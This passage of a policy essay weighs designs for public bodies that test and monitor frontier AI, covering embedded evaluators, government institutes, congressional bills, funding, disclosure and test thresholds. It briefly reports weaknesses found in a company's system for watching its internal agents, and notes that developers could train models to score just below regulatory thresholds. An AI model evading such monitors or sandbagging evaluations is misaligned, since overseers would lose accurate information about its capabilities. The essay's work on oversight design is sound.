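The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from employees who disagree with it.

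OpenAI's terms for delaying publication have a reasonable purpose. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, because attackers could exploit a flaw published before it is fixed. A fixed maximum delay would stop OpenAI from holding back a report just because it is embarrassing.

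Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the assessors "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety staff, called the promise an overstatement that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Its published terms are clearly narrower than Altman's promise, but the assessors had only just started, so it was too early to know what they would miss.

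### Warnings that led to decisions

Companies have acted fastest on specific technical faults. In 2025 CAISI found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified the repairs.

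A company's own tests can also trigger a decision it has planned in advance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The policy therefore required stronger safeguards. This resembles the signposts that the National Research Council proposed in 2010, except that OpenAI wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the result.

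METR's warning about acceleration had a less certain effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have influenced the timing, or Anthropic may have reached the same view from data it already had.

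The Hugging Face break-in seems to have led to more change than any test score. The attack worried the public as well as specialists, and Altman promised embedded evaluators after details of it came out. Singapore similarly set up its horizon-scanning programme after a terrorist plot and an epidemic. An incident is harder for a company to dispute than an unwelcome test score, which it can usually find some reason to doubt.

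None of the outside findings described here stopped a release. The British institute and CAISI test many models in private, so they may have prevented harm without the public knowing. But the warnings on public record have mostly led companies to fix faults and improve safeguards, which costs them much less than holding back a product.

### New names, new missions and the White House accord

Both government institutes have survived a change of ruling party. A Conservative government founded the British one, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not otherwise change. The institute would therefore no longer cover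 biased face recognition, which was Whittlestone and Clark's main example of something governments should measure.

The American institute changed more. Joe Biden's order on AI had led to its creation, and Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and told it to help American companies innovate and to guard them against foreign interference. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used in the name of national security. Despite its new name and official purpose, CAISI kept its agreements with the companies and went on testing for cyber and biological dangers.

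Three years is too short a record to judge whether any of these bodies will last. An observer would have expected OTA to close soon during its troubles of 1977, but would have thought it safe in 1992, three years before it closed. The EU AI Office has had its main powers for only four months, and no embedded evaluator has been at work for as long as six months.

Private evaluators may soon have many more clients. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December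 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors should apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their embedded evaluators to the accord, although OpenAI's terms for Transluce are much narrower than Anthropic's for METR. Because the commitments are voluntary, the administration could criticise a company that misses a deadline, but it could not use the accord to make an auditor's findings public.

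## Which designs for an AI monitoring body the record supports

The White House accord relies on companies keeping their promises. Some members of Congress would rather give a government body legal power over AI developers, and others want an office to advise Congress. Researchers had proposed several designs before this year's incidents.

### The proposals

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 programme would have required the least of companies, because governments would keep measuring systems already on sale. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that developers and outside testers report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator. The coordinator would rely on others for testing and pass serious reports to whoever could prepare a defence. If a model proved good at hacking water companies, for example, the agency that protects them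 would hear about it early.

Tudor and Warner (2019), in *The Congressional Futures Office*, proposed a new congressional office after interviewing more than 40 people, most of whom worked or had worked in Congress. They argued that Congress has plenty of information but too few people to absorb it. The House and Senate science committees, for instance, lost 42 per cent of their staff between 1985 and 2015. Of the 32 policymaking tasks Tudor and Warner listed, they found 17 that involved scientific expertise and that Congress did badly or inconsistently. Their office would concentrate on immediate needs, such as a quick technical check of a draft bill, and would rely more on outside experts than on its own specialists. They opposed simply reopening the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), partly because votes to restore its funding had split almost entirely along party lines.

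Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill to revive OTA, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026. It would create a Congressional Office of Technology required to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers could join its staff for up to a year while on leave from universities or companies. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, less than a third of OTA's last budget even before adjusting for inflation.

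Earlier versions of the 2026 bill failed. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democratic sponsors and one other for a bill that died in committee. LegiScan lists 32 sponsors in 2022 and 11 in 2023, all Democrats. The 2026 bill started with only five, but one is a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed a rival design in its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill for an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor.

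Other bills would put the work in the Commerce Department. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law and authorise its funding (*Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, Roll Call, 2026). Three broader bills followed. All three would create a new regulator and a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, 2026).

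| Proposal | Host | Who would do the work | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Futures Office | Congress | Small staff with a network of outside experts | Policy brief from 2019 |
| Congressional Office of Technology | Congress | Staff, possibly including experts on leave | Introduced in the House on 29 October |
| Tech CONNECT Act | Congress | A science and technology adviser's office | Draft published in July |
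| CAISI bill | Commerce Department | CAISI | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Private verifiers | Revised since its introduction in July |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Private verifiers, with government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft published on 2 December |

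None of the bills is law. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them under a Democratic majority.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to keep the support of both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republicans and two Democrats as sponsors of the July version, which the House sent to two committees. That version would have overridden state safeguards, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The revised version does not override stronger state laws, but Obernolte, who led the original with the Democrat Lori Trahan, has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not say why he has not joined. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the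 three bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who likes it partly because it leaves room for her state's own rules.

### How AI differs from OTA's subjects

For its electricity study, OTA could consult rival utilities that disagreed about policy but understood the grid. But a few companies hold the most important evidence about frontier AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied on scores from unreleased models, which a panel of professors could not have supplied.

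Testing also requires computing power and people whom AI companies are eager to hire. If each tester costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, an office with a $6 million annual budget could employ 20 and would have nothing left for computing. The British institute has more than ten times that budget. Congress barred the old OTA from operating test facilities, so a revived office would need either a change to that rule or a partner to do the testing.

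Borrowing staff for a year would help, but someone on leave from an AI company might have to judge that company's model and then go back to work there. A one-year visitor also could not see an 18-month study through, so the arrangement suits two-week answers much better than full assessments.

### The host

Testing has worked best in government departments. The British institute and CAISI have both tested models before release. But ministers can change what such bodies study, as the British minister did when he ended the institute's work on bias. Single officials also ordered the closure of two American foresight offices in 2025.

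Ministers have less control over an office that belongs to the legislature, and its staff can learn what committees are about to vote on. Tudor and Warner consider this contact with committees essential. A Senate aide told them that GAO, Congress's audit agency, would need six to eight months just to staff a study of face recognition, so the aide was doing the research alone. GAO's science team is much larger than it was in 2019 and now answers some questions within a day, which weakens Tudor and Warner's case for a separate office. A legislature can also close its own office in a single budget, as Congress did with OTA.

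An independent foundation would be freer of both, but the Danish Board of Technology lost its role in parliament despite its independence. No host has proved safe enough to do the whole job, so the record supports dividing it. An executive agency would run the tests, and a small team in the legislature, perhaps inside GAO, would have a legal right to see the results.

Members of Congress would probably object that two bodies duplicate work, as they did about OTA for more than twenty years. Good evaluators are also scarce. But only the executive agency would need a full testing staff. The legislative team would need a few people who can understand and question the results. The team should also have money to pay a different evaluator to repeat an important test, because if both bodies relied on the same testers' data, they would repeat the same mistakes.

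### The governing board

Tudor and Warner report that about a quarter of OTA's studies were for committees that a Board member chaired. They think a board of that kind would now deadlock. Under their plan, a joint committee with members from both parties and chambers would elect a director, who could then choose projects without asking permission for each one. They argue that drawing the joint committee's members from the standing committees that deal with science would give the office protectors. The budget committees have protected the Congressional Budget Office in this way, because although they criticise it, they have an interest in defending an office they can influence.

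The plan may give politicians too little to do. In France and Germany, where the offices have lasted, members of parliament write or approve the reports. A joint committee that met every few years to elect a director might hardly notice if the office closed. Members could instead choose the main questions each year and receive the results in person, while the director controlled hiring, test methods and findings. The Federation of American Scientists credits a similar separation with building trust in OTA. Giving members more to do might not protect the office, though, since OTA's Board had plenty to do and could not prevent OTA's closure.

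At the other extreme, the July version of the FRONTIER Act created its regulator, an under secretary for AI security, in a single line of the definitions, as the LessWrong forum essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. This official would write the rules for companies' safety plans and for the verifiers. The commerce secretary would appoint the official and could presumably dismiss one who caused trouble. A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons, would give the official some protection, which OTA's directors lacked.

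### Protected funding

Writing CAISI into law would make it more secure, but a law that authorises funding doesn't provide the money. Congress has to do that in a separate bill, usually every year, as OTA's supporters found.

Congress could fund the monitoring body for several years at once, or charge AI developers a fee. If six developers shared the British institute's annual cost of about £66 million, each would pay about £11 million. The older technology offices (OTA, the British and German offices, GAO's team and the Dutch Rathenau Instituut) have all depended on money that a parliament or ministry could cut, so none provides a direct test of this idea.

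A monitor funded by fees from the companies it watches may become reluctant to upset them. The risk is smaller if the law sets the fee and the treasury collects it, because a company cannot then stop paying after a bad result. A company that gives an evaluator free computing power can still withdraw it. Secure funding could also make a monitor complacent. OTA was slow even though it had to ask for money every year, and a monitor with guaranteed income would have even less reason to hurry. A five-year grant with a public review in the fourth year would be a reasonable compromise, although a determined majority could repeal that too.

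### The power to compel information

In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The redactions in METR's study of Anthropic support this argument, as does the gap between the "employee-like access" OpenAI promised and the terms it later gave its assessors.

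The bills differ in how they would compel companies to provide information. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report serious safety incidents to the under secretary, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models used only by their own staff (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions, but his MONITOR Act would rely on private verification organisations.

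A monitor with the legal power to demand information could still begin with a friendly request. OTA, with powerful committee chairs behind it, never needed its subpoena. Compulsion may spoil cooperation that works, since METR got more access at Anthropic than it had expected, and a company facing a legal demand might let its lawyers hand over as little as possible. But the monitor would need the power most with a company that refused to cooperate, which voluntary agreements cannot force to share information.

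The evidence is stronger for requiring companies to report certain facts than for giving the monitoring body unlimited access. The law might set out a short list, including incidents, test scores for internal models and the date each model became available to staff. METR found those dates and scores useful, and an official could check whether a company had supplied them. Employees also need a safe way to report that their company gave a false answer, and ARI found that the July bill didn't provide one.

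If a developer chooses and pays its private verifier, the verifier has a reason to please it. The July bill directed the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. Having the government assign verifiers would remove more of that incentive than such rules would.

### Users and advice

OTA had few defenders beyond the committee chairs. The 2019 bill would have let any member of Congress request a study, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Tudor and Warner also favor serving as many members as possible. They would offer some services mainly because members value them, and use the goodwill to support less popular work, such as looking for distant problems.

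A small office could easily get more requests than it can handle. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked two questions a year and each answer took three working days, the office would need almost 15 people for that alone. With 20 staff, it would have about five left for everything else. It could reduce the load by publishing its answers, so that members didn't repeat each other's questions, and by limiting each member to one substantial request a year. Germany's example suggests that an office doesn't have to serve every member, but an American monitor has more reason to try because control of Congress shifts more abruptly.

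The same caution applies to recommendations. An AI monitor that told Congress which law to pass would be less useful to both sides than OTA, which laid out policy options. But the monitor should state its measurements bluntly. If it finds that a model can break into a typical company network without help, presenting that as one of several views would mislead readers.

George Brown, who sat on OTA's Board, wanted clearer advice. The need for it is greater in an emergency, when a minister may have only a day to choose. Officials can address this by agreeing beforehand what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. The SAFE AI Act divides the work in a similar way, in that evaluators would test the model and the commerce secretary would decide whether to block it.

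### Publication and secrecy

The 2019 bill required the new office to publish all its final reports. That rule suits a study of fusion energy better than a test that shows how to make a weapon. Under the July FRONTIER Act, companies could remove material from their published reports to protect trade secrets, methods of preventing risk, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These exemptions are so broad that a company could probably use them to withhold most embarrassing facts.

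Companies have fair reasons for some secrecy, but a test's result usually reveals much less than its method. A monitor could publish that a model had completed seven of ten hacking tasks but withhold the tasks. A group of legislators with security clearance could read the full report, as members of Congress could with OTA's classified study of missile defence. In the public version, the monitor should state what it has left out and whether the missing material would change the conclusion, as METR's terms at Anthropic allowed.

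The company should not make the final decision on what to remove. An official outside both the company and the testing team could settle disputes by a fixed date.

### Timing

OTA's full assessments usually took about 18 months or longer. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, found that the efficiency with which AI models used experiments in AI research had doubled about every three months. If an ability doubles every d months, it grows over t months by a factor of

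2^(t/d)

With a three-month doubling time, an 18-month assessment spans six doublings, so a description of the models written at the start would be out by a factor of 64 (2⁶) at the end.

| Age of the measurement | Growth if the ability doubles every 3 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 18 months | 64 times | 6 times |
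| 26 months, the average in OTA's 1993 review | About 400 times | 13 times |

The last column uses METR's 2025 doubling time for task length. Even at that slower pace, an 18-month-old description would be badly out of date.

Jaffe and Sherburn's trend began in December 2025, so it covered only about three doublings when they published, and nobody knows whether it will continue for six more. And a model that uses experiments 64 times as efficiently does not do 64 times as much good or harm. Still, a monitor has to plan for the possibility that the trend continues.

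Suppose an index of some dangerous ability stands at 100 on 1 January 2027 and doubles every three months, and officials want to act when it reaches 1,000. It gets there at the end of October 2027. An assessment begun in January would appear in July 2028, eight months too late. Quarterly tests would show 800 on 1 October and 1,600 on 1 January, so officials who waited for a test to show at least 1,000 would be two months late. But they could infer from the October result that the index would probably reach 1,000 within about a month, and order another test for early November.

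A monitor could therefore work at three speeds. It would test each important new model within about two weeks and report only the scores and their margins of error. Every quarter, it would compare the new scores with the old ones, check whether the test still worked, and explain what had changed. Slower assessments would cover matters that change over years, such as who should be liable for damage, which agencies have legal powers, and what happens to workers.

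The slow assessments would set out policy options for different levels of ability instead of for a particular date. One chapter might consider Congress's options if the index passed 1,000, and another its options at 5,000. Members would then use the latest quarterly figure to choose which chapter to read. The team would write its account of current models last.

Fast work has its own risks, as OTA learned from the dispute over Ashton Carter's missile-defence paper. Critics would have less to dispute if the two-week reports contained only measurements and no judgements about policy. A second team could check the calculations within the two weeks, but it could not settle whether the test was a good one.

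The bills also have a timing problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. On the three-month trend, that is another six doublings. Good rules take time to write, but Congress could require companies to submit basic test scores within 60 days and leave the more complicated standards until later. The House Science Committee's draft for CAISI gives the Commerce Department 60 days to set up the centre (House Science Committee, 2026).

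### Scored forecasts

For questions about the coming months, results from the forecasting tournaments support having a monitor give probabilities and score them, rather than describe the future in words or publish no forecasts.

Publishing scores could hurt the monitor, but it would also help supporters defend it. Events that the monitor had given a 5 per cent chance would sometimes happen, and an opponent could cite one of those forecasts at a budget hearing. Opponents will find mistakes anyway, as critics of OTA did. With a full list of forecasts, a defender can show how often events given a 5 per cent chance happened. If about one in 20 did, those forecasts were well calibrated.

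The evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where forecasters risk little more than their reputation. Nobody knows whether staff whose budget depended on Congress would stay as honest, or whether members would forgive a well-calibrated forecaster for missing something important. Forecasts of the monitor's own test results would be a safe start because they are unlikely to cause a political fight.

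### Thresholds that oblige someone to respond

A threshold specifies in advance which official will act and what they will do. This is meant to prevent the lack of follow-through seen after Britain's 2016 coronavirus exercise. OpenAI's safety policy already contains thresholds, but if a public body set them, the company would no longer decide whether to act.

The obligation can be weak, such as a minister having to reply in public within 30 days, or strong, such as a law automatically stopping a release. The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

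Automatic rules are risky because tests are noisy. If a rule applied to any model that passed at least 70 per cent of 50 tasks, a model whose true success rate was 60 per cent would reach the threshold by luck about one time in ten. With 20 tests of such models a year, officials would face about two false alarms, each of which might hold up a harmless product. Companies would also have a reason to train models to score just below the threshold.

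Requiring a model to fail a second test before any ban would cut false alarms to about one every five or six years, if luck were the only source of error. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent would still fail both tests, as intended, about 94 per cent of the time. The second test would have to use new tasks, because a fault in the original ones would affect both results. New tasks would also make it harder for a company to train its model to stay just within the threshold.

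The first result should still oblige the minister to respond, because waiting for certainty could use up the time the warning gives. The minister could have two weeks to order the second test and 30 days to tell a legislative committee what the government would do. The minister might decide to do nothing, but would have to give reasons that the committee could question.
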